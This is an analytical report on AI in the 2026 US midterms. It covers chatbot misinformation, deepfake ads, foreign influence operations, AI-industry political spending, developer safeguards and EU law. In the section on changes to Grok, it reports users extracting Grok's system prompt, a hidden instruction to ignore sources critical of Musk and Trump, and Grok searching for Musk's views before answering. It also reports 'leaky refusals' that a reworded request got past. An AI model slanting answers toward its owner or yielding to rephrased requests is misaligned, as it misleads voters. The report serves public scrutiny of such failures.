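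Nobody has admitted making the video, so the evidence is weaker than in New Hampshire. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, judged that someone had probably generated or altered it with AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian network, partly because the accounts that spread it had shared the network's earlier material. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Are the AI Deepfake Videos Targeting Sherrod Brown and James Talarico?* also reports that a similar video targeted Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, and used the name and photographs of a former intern. Farid called that video a "fairly low-tech fake", and the intern said the statements it attributed to her were "completely made up".

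Almost 24 hours after the Talarico video appeared, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview still repeated its accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. The likely cause is a data void, a topic with few reliable sources. When someone has just invented an accusation, a chatbot's search tool may find only the posts that spread it and copies of them, which the model then summarises. Journalists and fact-checkers eventually publish reliable reports, and the answers improve, as they did for Talarico.

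A shortage of reliable sources does not fully excuse the answers. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. A company can automatically check whether a cited page supports a claim before showing the claim to users. Brandt, the former US intelligence official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, adds that many search engines already warn users when results are limited.

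How quickly a company corrects a false answer matters as much as how often its product gives it. Suppose 2,000 people an hour ask about a rumour and half are told it is true. After 24 hours, 24,000 people have read the false answer, compared with 6,000 if the company had corrected it after six hours. An audit could measure this by asking each product about new rumours every few hours and recording when it stops repeating them.

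Brandt argues that a chatbot gives a false claim more authority and a much wider audience than a social media post does. The greater authority is plausible because the user sees an answer rather than a stranger's post, but the wider audience is unproven. The video's 850,000 views are public, but only Google and Microsoft know how many people asked their products about Talarico and received the false claim. Talarico won the election, though the video may still have lost him votes. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots or benefited by accident.

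### Campaigning for the chatbot's answer

American campaigns now openly try to influence chatbot answers. The progressive group Run for Something offers CampSight, a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation publishes research on which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, as quoted in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026).

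Campaigns have reason to make the effort even if voters don't trust chatbots much. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, 1 percent of voters named AI as their most credible source of election information. But one in five planned to use it to research a race, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary.

A candidate who publishes a clear, accurate page about her policies helps chatbots answer voters correctly, but such a page can also fill a data void with one side's account. National candidates attract thousands of independent articles, but a candidate for county commissioner may attract none, so her own website could supply most of a chatbot's answer. Even if the page is accurate, a voter may mistake the answer for an independent assessment. A chatbot could reduce this risk by stating that its information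 came from the candidate.

### AI-made advertising

Campaign adverts made with AI became common in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 by May and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on showing them. The count reached 220 by 11 October, with $137 million spent, and close to 300 by the last weekend of the campaign, with more than $187 million spent. That spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure of about $50,000, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

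The Wesleyan Media Project finds these adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and watching for synthetic images in the advertising it already tracks, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers describe their total as an undercount. Only 27 percent of the adverts found by October had a disclaimer, and co-director Michael Franz acknowledges in the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that "we miss less obvious uses of AI".

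The dollar figure can also make AI's role look larger than it was, because it includes the whole cost of promoting an advert even if AI only enhanced part of it. A campaign that spent $1 million showing a commercial with one synthetic scene adds the full $1 million. The total is therefore a fair guide to how widely campaigns showed adverts that used any AI, but not to how much synthetic material voters saw.

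Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81 percent of the adverts and 88 percent of the spending by October. Lower costs are part of the appeal. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports an estimate by Fred Davis, who makes campaign adverts, that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

Some adverts were plainly absurd, such as one that put Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse. Others were easier to mistake for real footage. One showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading out his old tweets and adding comments he had never made.

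AI-generated footage can fool people even when it is absurd and labelled. In North Carolina, state senator Michael Lee ran an advert showing his opponent Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio, in physically impossible poses. The advert had an AI disclaimer, but Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) reports that supporters asked Bichler how Lee had got into her studio and why she had let him film her. The anecdote shows that some viewers believed the advert, but not how many did or whether it changed their votes.

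Candidates who lose may overestimate what such adverts do. US Representative Thomas Massie blamed his primary defeat in Kentucky partly on a synthetic video showing him checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes him calling it "very effective on the Boomers". But a group supporting Massie had also run an unlabelled AI-made advert showing his opponent fleeing a battlefield. Nobody can tell whether either video affected the result without comparing similar voters who did and did not see it.

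### Reports of foreign operations

In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that people linked to Iran had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. Real news outlets around the world, mostly small and medium-sized ones, published almost 100 of these articles. OpenAI can see what its users ask for, so its evidence that the operation used AI is stronger than an outsider's analysis of the finished text. But outsiders cannot check OpenAI's records, and the company sees only what people do with its own products.

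The operation began publishing in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's report. Most of its articles were about US-Iran relations, and they became more frequent after the two countries went to war in February 2026. This timing and subject matter make the case poor evidence of interference in the midterms, though it is still good evidence that AI-written propaganda can get past editors.

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes this operation and two others that researchers reported before the vote.

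| Operation | Reported by | Known scale | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked articles | OpenAI | About 100 articles under invented names | Readers of real news outlets; number unknown |
| Doppelgänger, backed by the Russian state | Alethea, a threat intelligence firm | More than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts on X and 1,000 bots | Aimed at the US, Israel and France; number of real readers unknown |
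| Three China-linked groups of accounts | Graphika, a social network analysis firm | Active on X before the midterms | Mostly each group's own circle |

The number of posts is a poor measure of influence. Bots can inflate both the post count and the apparent response, so an operation with 150,000 posts may reach fewer voters than one false article in a trusted local paper. The Chinese accounts seem to have had hardly any real audience.

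### Why the midterms seemed unaffected

The midterms passed without major disruption, and the Democrats won a landslide. El-Sayed and Talarico won despite the synthetic adverts against them. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but that their efforts appeared minimal overall. Reporters found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

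Basil Smikle, a Democratic consultant, argued in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that many of the adverts were too absurd to work, and that voters respond better to true stories from real people. One Texas voter remembered thinking that an advert was "so clearly fake", but could not recall what it was about.

This explanation may be right, but the way researchers find AI adverts biases the evidence towards it. Obviously AI-made adverts are easier to notice, so the ones that strategists remember and criticise are probably cruder than the ones that went unnoticed. If a realistic synthetic scene did persuade voters, researchers may never have counted it.

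The election results are also weak evidence. More than 90 percent of the known spending on AI adverts supported Republicans, in a year when voters were turning against the party anyway. A candidate who lost by eight points might have lost by nine without the adverts, or by seven. The results matched the final polls, but that is evidence only against a large shift in the last few days. The people polled had already seen months of AI adverts, so any effect on their preferences would have been in the polls too.

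The assessments support the narrower conclusion that AI did not cause a visible upset. A one-point effect could still have decided a close local race without appearing in any national account of the election.

### Operations that nobody found

Case reports describe only the operations that someone detected and chose to disclose. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that investigators may have stopped some attempts quietly and may discover others much later, and that targets have reasons to keep silent. Clumsy operations are also easier to catch, so the known cases probably make foreign operators look less competent than they are.

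Researchers could estimate the number of undetected operations with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose an AI company finds 20 operations, an outside team finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The outside team has found 30 percent of the company's cases. If it also found 30 percent of all operations, there were about 50, and 21 of them are on neither list. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams tend to catch the same clumsy operations, the overlap is misleadingly large and the real total is higher than 50. The method would also require companies to share their full lists, including cases they have not announced.

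### Was the danger overstated?

Predictions that AI would upend elections have so far been wrong. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, a vice-president of the European Commission warned that deepfakes could act like "an atomic bomb", but EU-funded monitors found no major disinformation incident, according to MS NOW's *California’s solution to fight AI disinformation is worse than the problem* (2024). PolitiFact found that AI did not drive two of the most prominent falsehoods in the last weeks of the 2024 US campaign, including the fabricated story about immigrants eating pets. The New Hampshire calls stood out partly because nobody repeated them. People have always been able to mislead voters with rumours, and a shortage of fake material has rarely held them back.

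*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that exaggerated warnings about AI could themselves reduce trust in elections and satisfaction with democracy.

The main reply is that looking for a single decisive fake misses gradual damage. C.J. Robinson, in *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, accepts that deepfakes played no large part in the 2024 US election, but cites a European report that followed cases in eleven countries and describes how AI images "pollute" political information. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, makes a similar argument about the midterms. He considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes, and one that election results cannot measure.

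When people know that convincing fakes exist, politicians can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at her rally, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had photographed it (Jackson and Conroy, *Apocalypse later?*). Trump didn't need an AI tool to make this claim, so safeguards on image generators could not have stopped it. A chatbot that reliably recognised genuine photographs could help, but the Brennan tests suggest that voters cannot yet depend on one.

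The sceptics have the better evidence on election results, at least for large and visible effects. The claim of gradual damage is plausible but mostly untested. Testing it would require surveys that follow the same people over several elections and record what they saw. A University of California San Diego survey found that 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. More Republicans than Democrats were concerned (66 percent against 58), although most of the known AI adverts supported Republicans. The concern could come from the fakes people saw or from months of warnings about fakes, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

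## Evidence on the concentration of influence

An AI company can gain influence over an election without producing a fake video or a false answer. It may run the chatbot that most voters consult, change that chatbot's political answers, or help elect the people who will regulate it. These forms of influence need to be measured separately, because a company with few users can still be a large donor, and one with many users may never change its chatbot's political answers.

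### How few systems answer most questions

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. If three chatbots answer 60, 25 and 15 percent of voters' questions, the index is 3,600 + 625 + 225 = 4,450. Dividing 10,000 by 4,450 shows that this market is about as concentrated as one with 2.2 equal firms. The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

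Counting each brand separately can understate concentration. If the two smaller chatbots run on the same model, a flaw in that model can affect 40 percent of the questions. Treating them as one system gives shares of 60 and 40 percent, and the index rises to 5,200.

These shares are only illustrative because companies do not publish how many election questions their products answer. Metaxa and Engler cite a study in which language models account for 2.9 percent of all time spent online, but that figure does not show each company's share. Website traffic is a poor substitute because it includes people who want help with homework or computer code and misses those who use a phone app or read an AI summary above their search results.

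Even partial data would be useful. If a survey found only that the leading chatbot answers 60 percent of election questions, the index would have to be between 3,600 (many tiny rivals) and 5,200 (one rival with the other 40 percent), both far above 1,800.

The result depends more on whether researchers count search summaries. Suppose 80 of every 100 AI answers about an election are summaries from one search company, and the three chatbots share the other 20 in the same proportions as before. If the search company also owns the second-largest chatbot, it supplies 85 of the 100 answers, and the index is about 7,380. It also replaces the owner of the largest chatbot as the leading company. Researchers could settle the matter by asking people in a survey which product gave them their last answer about the election, even if they had not looked for one.

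### When different systems make the same mistake

Even with a low concentration index, voters would not be protected if competing products made the same errors. Researchers can measure this overlap by asking two systems the same questions and counting how often both give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two systems each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. A voter who receives a wrong answer from one system and checks it with the other will see the error confirmed 9 times in 20, compared with at most about 4 times in 20 if the errors were independent.

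The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit found a worse case, in which five of six models, each from a different company, gave Arizona's old time limit for fixing a mail-ballot signature. A voter who got the old limit from one model and then tried another of the six at random would have had a four in five chance of getting it again. Arizona's rule was new, so this overlap is probably much higher than usual. Breaking up a large AI company would not have corrected the error if every company's search tool was finding the same outdated pages.

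The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots from four companies shared a slant as well as errors, sending too many voters to the same two parties. Developers' similar backgrounds may be one cause. Metaxa and Engler report that models tend to resemble their developers ideologically, by region and by language, so several American products could lean the same way even if the companies had no contact.

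### Changes to Grok's political answers

The best-documented changes to a chatbot's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who got Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone and that the company had removed it.

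On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts, review every change to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In June, Grok wrote that since 2016, right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this false, accused Grok of parroting the legacy media and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies, in what Metaxa and Engler call the "infamous MechaHitler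 incident".

xAI deleted the line, but its later apology gave a different cause. An update had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours, the company said, and these made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. That same month, users saw from the displayed reasoning of the new Grok 4 that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should align itself with its maker, and changed the prompt again.

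Outsiders could confirm what Grok wrote because its replies on X are public. After May, they could read the published prompts and test a change by running the same questions through the API with the old and new prompts. But they couldn't check whether a published prompt was the one in use, who had approved a change, or what xAI had altered in training. In its July explanation, xAI blamed old instructions rather than the line people had noticed in the published prompt, so outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

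The record shows that Musk wanted to change one of Grok's answers for political reasons and that no outside body had to approve the change, but it does not prove that he ordered any particular answer. Grok may also look worse than its competitors because it answers in public. A similar change to another company's private chatbot might go unnoticed for much longer.

The owners of AI systems also openly change how those systems answer political questions. Metaxa and Engler describe how Google first restricted Gemini's responses about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and more recently moved towards presenting both sides of political questions. Voters can object to a policy that is public, but the company still decides what it is.

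### Two networks with opposed aims

AI companies' executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who have invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The totals in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Leading the Future's donations from Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*.

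| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named backers | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's non-profit |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national framework | Stronger safeguards, keeping state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
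| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future argues that a single national framework would create jobs and help the United States compete with China. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) that the group wanted to protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers".

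When it made its first donation in February, Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safeguards, and that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. By July, Anthropic (2026) considered transparency rules insufficient and wanted governments to be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Both sides could still profit from the rules they prefer. Light regulation would save Leading the Future's donors money, and strict regulation may cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that has invested less in safety.

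The two groups' positions are closer than their adverts suggest. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says both groups accept some safeguards and agree on protecting children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state law.

### Following the money

Published totals differ because they include different things. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its Federal Election Commission filing for the first quarter of 2026, lists $25 million received from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and $10 million passed to other committees, but no direct spending for or against a candidate. Two affiliates, Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans), buy most of the adverts.

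By 14 October, the main committee had paid out $52.2 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding the $52.2 million to the affiliates' spending would count much of the money twice. Citation Needed avoids this by counting only the network's $37.3 million in direct spending on federal races. NDTV Profit's higher figure may include state races, such as more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race.

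Some of the money is hard to trace. Each network includes a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Another affiliate, Building the Future, started running adverts in mid-October. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed $2.51 million of its spending on a South Carolina Senate race. Its latest available income figures ended on 30 September, when it had raised nothing.

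Anthropic says that Public First's non-profit cannot use the company's $40 million to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a grant for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the non-profit's $80 million.

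### What the spending achieved

The biggest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. By Citation Needed's count, that was nearly all the network's spending against candidates nationwide. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost.

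The result is weak evidence that money decides elections, because the side that spent less won. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore removed an opponent without gaining an ally. Its spending may still have frightened other legislators, which was the purpose of similar spending by the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. Researchers would struggle to measure that effect, because it would consist mostly of bills that legislators decided not to introduce.

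The attack on Bores also lost Leading the Future some donor support. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

By late October, both networks had mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. It is therefore not surprising that 41 of Leading the Future's candidates won. If it had chosen 48 candidates who each had a 90 percent chance of winning, about 43 would have won without its help.

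The network's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, by Stan's count, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, but 2026 was a Democratic landslide, so the loss doesn't show that the money backfired.

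A Republican primary in Montana is just as hard to interpret. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) that he could not compete with the $877,000 in adverts that a super PAC in the same network ran for his opponent. But he lost by 30 points, and no experiment on political adverts suggests that adverts alone could produce a gap that large.

Many of the adverts funded by AI super PACs did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. A voter who watched either advert would learn nothing about the policy its funders wanted, which makes it harder for her to judge the alternatives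 even if every word was true.

The money also did not reliably buy agreement. After the election, McAdams called for federal guardrails on AI, and Donalds came out in favour of state regulations that the network's donors oppose. But Leading the Future may not need many loyal allies. Hunt pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. To find out whether the donations changed policy, researchers could record candidates' positions before they received support, then compare their later votes with those of similar members who received none.

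Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined. He had many political aims besides AI regulation, but he is the clearest case of one person who both controls a chatbot and finances campaigns. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of his money supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race.

### Is concentration itself a failure?

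In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a US group that wants stricter campaign finance laws, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few individuals. It contends that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a reason why the effect could outlast one election. Public institutions have to decide what counts as "safe" AI and hold developers to it, so a company that helps choose the members of those institutions is helping to choose who regulates it.

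The midterms do not support the claim that the industry drowned out the public. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Rival donors also exposed and attacked each other. But both donor networks promote AI, and voters who want much less of it have no comparable source of money.

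Competition between chatbots protects voters only if they can notice a slanted answer and find a better one elsewhere. Slant is hard to notice in private conversations, and a second chatbot is less useful when it makes the same errors.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a stronger guarantee against sudden changes because an owner cannot alter a copy that someone else already has. But most people use a company-hosted product with a system prompt they can't see. The downloaded model may also have its own slant. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which releases its weights, refused about 33 percent of prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China. Other developers can retrain such a model, but voters would still have to trust whoever did it.

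US campaign finance law does not cap independent spending, because of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*. Political parties can apply some pressure. The Democratic Party will require candidates who want to join its 2028 presidential primary debates to denounce certain adverts by outside groups, but it cannot stop the groups from running them.

The case for a governance failure is strongest where an owner can secretly change a chatbot's political answers. A large market share or donation is not by itself a failure, since it may have harmed nobody. Despite its gaps, campaign finance law let reporters trace most of the money in the Bores race to named donors within months. No US law requires a similar public record when a company changes the instructions behind its chatbot's answers about candidates.

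## Records of how developers and regulators respond to failures

A developer may not know about an error until someone reports it, but is then responsible for how quickly and fully it responds. Outsiders can measure part of that response, though only the developer knows some of the most useful facts.

### Four measures of a response

Time to acknowledgment runs from the first public report of an error to the company's first reply. Time to correction runs from the same report until the product stops giving the wrong answer. Recurrence is the share of reworded questions that still produce the error after the correction. Disclosure is whether the company says publicly what went wrong, how many people received the wrong answer and what it changed.

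Outsiders can seldom observe exactly when a company corrects a failure. If a tester gets a false answer on Monday morning and a true one on Thursday morning, the company fixed the problem at some point in those three days.

Recurrence needs its own measure because a company can fix one instance of a failure without fixing its cause. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, in March 2025. It then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* (2025). Publishing a reliable fact-check doesn't guarantee that chatbots will correct their answers either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after it wrote about those claims, and several models gave misinformation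 both times.

If a tester asks 20 independent, reworded questions after a fix and every answer is right, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

### Grok's ballot deadlines

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, Grok was telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which would have kept Kamala Harris off the ballot there. The deadline had not passed in any of them. Only paying X subscribers could use Grok at the time, but people shared its answer in posts that reached millions.

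On 5 August, the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee elections, wrote to Elon Musk. Their letter gave 31 July as the date of the correction, so Grok had repeated the claim for about ten days. As a broader safeguard, they asked that Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT was supposed to do. In late August, about five weeks after the first false answers, Grok began directing users to Vote.gov instead.

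The correction fixed one false claim, while the redirect was meant to protect voters from errors that nobody had yet reported. But Vote.gov mainly explains how to register and doesn't list candidates or the deadlines for getting on the ballot, so a voter who wanted to know whether Harris could still run in Minnesota would not have found the answer there. Prem and Kshirsagar found no later update to the redirect, so it is unclear what became of it. They also call the site Vote.gov in one place and Vote.org, which belongs to a private non-profit, in another.

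On disclosure, xAI is not known to have explained how the error arose or how many subscribers received it.

### The Talarico answers

The false accusation against James Talarico appeared on 20 October 2026, and Google's and Microsoft's tools were repeating it the next morning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms* reports that neither company responded to NewsGuard's request for comment, but both later replied to AFP. Google said its systems had "quickly updated", and Microsoft said Copilot had identified the claim as fabricated once more information was available.

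Neither company said when its answers changed. When AFP tested the tools again, they cited fact-checkers, and Arab News published AFP's report before the vote on 3 November. The correction therefore took between one day and two weeks. One day would be a good response to a new rumour, but two weeks would have lasted through the rest of early voting in Texas. "Quickly" could describe either, and only the companies' own records can show how long the correction took.

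Microsoft's explanation that the situation was developing rapidly is reasonable for the first hours. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the same Russian network had made a similar accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in 2024, so a company could have prepared for this type of claim even though it could not have predicted this particular one.

Google's procedure for handling breaking news is not public. *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* (Bansal, 2025) describes how contract workers check routine answers. They rate each answer alone and then meet to agree on a verdict, which sometimes takes days. This process may improve the product over time, but it is too slow to stop a rumour.

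### What the developers promised

The first major commitments were voluntary. In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference against the deceptive use of AI in elections. The accord dealt mainly with fake content. Just Security warned in *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* (2024) that the companies' policies were often too vague to enforce. Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that in March 2026 Senator Mark Warner again urged companies to act against deceptive material.

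The table compares the six developers' positions before the midterms.

| Company | Promises | Tests it describes | Publishes | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Official voting data and vote counts in answers; no mass campaign messages | Political bias | Reports on misuse | Source links; whether an image came from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Official voting data in answers and a link to TurboVote; no deceptive campaigns | Even-handedness, misuse, use of web search | Test scores; method and data for even-handedness | The even-handedness score |
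| Google | Official voting data in search and Gemini; limits on misleading election images | None in its election policy | Reports on influence operations; an archive of political adverts | Image watermarks; who paid for an advert |
| Microsoft | Reliable election answers from Copilot | Testing, without details | A general post on election information | Copilot's answers |
| Meta | AI labels and official links on its social networks | None for Meta AI | A policy that leaves out Meta AI | Labels on posts |
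| xAI | Nothing specific to Grok; X can label misleading posts | None for elections | Grok's system prompts | The prompts, but not whether they are the ones in use |

Sources disagree about whether Microsoft has an election policy. The Council on Foreign Relations counts a September post as an announcement of election safeguards, while Prem and Kshirsagar found no standalone policy for Copilot in October. In the post, Microsoft acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete", so the company knew about this weakness a month before the Talarico video. Microsoft (2026) also published a page encouraging civic participation, which is more about voters' skills than Copilot's.

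Anthropic gives the most detail about its tests. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 handled all of them properly, and Sonnet 4.6 handled all but one (99.8 percent). In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded properly 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time.

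In another test of more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus searched the web before answering 92 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 95 percent. But a model that searches can still misread a page or pick an old one, which may explain why IFPG found Claude wrong or outdated on about a third of voting questions. Anthropic disputes part of that test. Neither Anthropic's policy nor those of OpenAI and Google give the figure voters most need, the error rate for answers about how to vote.

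Richardson (2026) writes in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google prohibits content that misleads people about how, when and where to vote, and that it restricts or closes accounts that break the rule. A YouTube user who posted Gemini's wrong Pennsylvania deadline could therefore lose an account, but the policy sets no consequence for Google when Gemini gives the same date.

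### Late safeguards and leaky refusals

The most promising change in 2026 was to put official data directly into answers. All three companies with policies chose the same supplier, Democracy Works, which collects the data from state and local officials. This should reduce errors such as the one about the Pennsylvania deadline, but any mistake in the shared data could reach users of all three products.

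The data also arrived late. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) says that on 9 September Google Search had it, but the Gemini app would get it only "soon". Anthropic announced on 14 October that Claude would have it later that month, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). OpenAI announced that its version was live on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. Many states stop accepting registrations about four weeks before an election, so some voters who needed this help most had already missed the deadline to register.

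Promises about neutrality are harder to test. NPR's reporters asked five chatbots for voting recommendations in New York, and all five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for, say, the most left-leaning candidates, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list, KJZZ reports. IFPG's researchers call these "leaky refusals". They are a clear case of a failure that recurs when the question is reworded.

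It is less clear whether they broke a promise. A chatbot that names the candidates who best fit a voter's stated views is answering the voter's question, much as a voting guide does. It would be more worrying if the list were wrong or if the chatbot chose for someone who had given no preferences.

In a sample of 250,000 US conversations from late September, Anthropic found that 0.51 percent (about 1,275) were about elections and voting and 0.01 percent (about 25) asked for a voting recommendation, according to Financial Express. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of conversations, so outsiders still can't calculate how many voters a faulty answer might reach.

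### European law

The Digital Services Act, one of three EU laws that cover parts of the problem, applies to online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission has designated such a service, its owner must assess each year how the service could harm elections and civic debate, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

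The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, so the AI features built into them fall within these assessments. A separate chatbot is harder to classify because legislators wrote the law for services that host or find other people's content. A designated service's duty concerns risks to society as a whole, so one wrong deadline is not a breach. But a company that ignored repeated reports of wrong deadlines might struggle to defend its risk assessment.

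The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended to influence an election's outcome or how people vote. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards. The category depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot that influences voters by accident would not qualify, though a campaign's texting bot that argues for a candidate probably would. The category also excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvassing route.

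These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. France's next presidential election, expected in April 2027, will take place before then.

The regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires political adverts to carry a label and information about who paid, how much and for which election, and it limits the use of personal data to target people. It covers messages that someone pays for or that a political campaign produces, so it does not cover a chatbot's ordinary answer about a candidate, even if the candidate's staff wrote the web page the answer draws on.

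### American law

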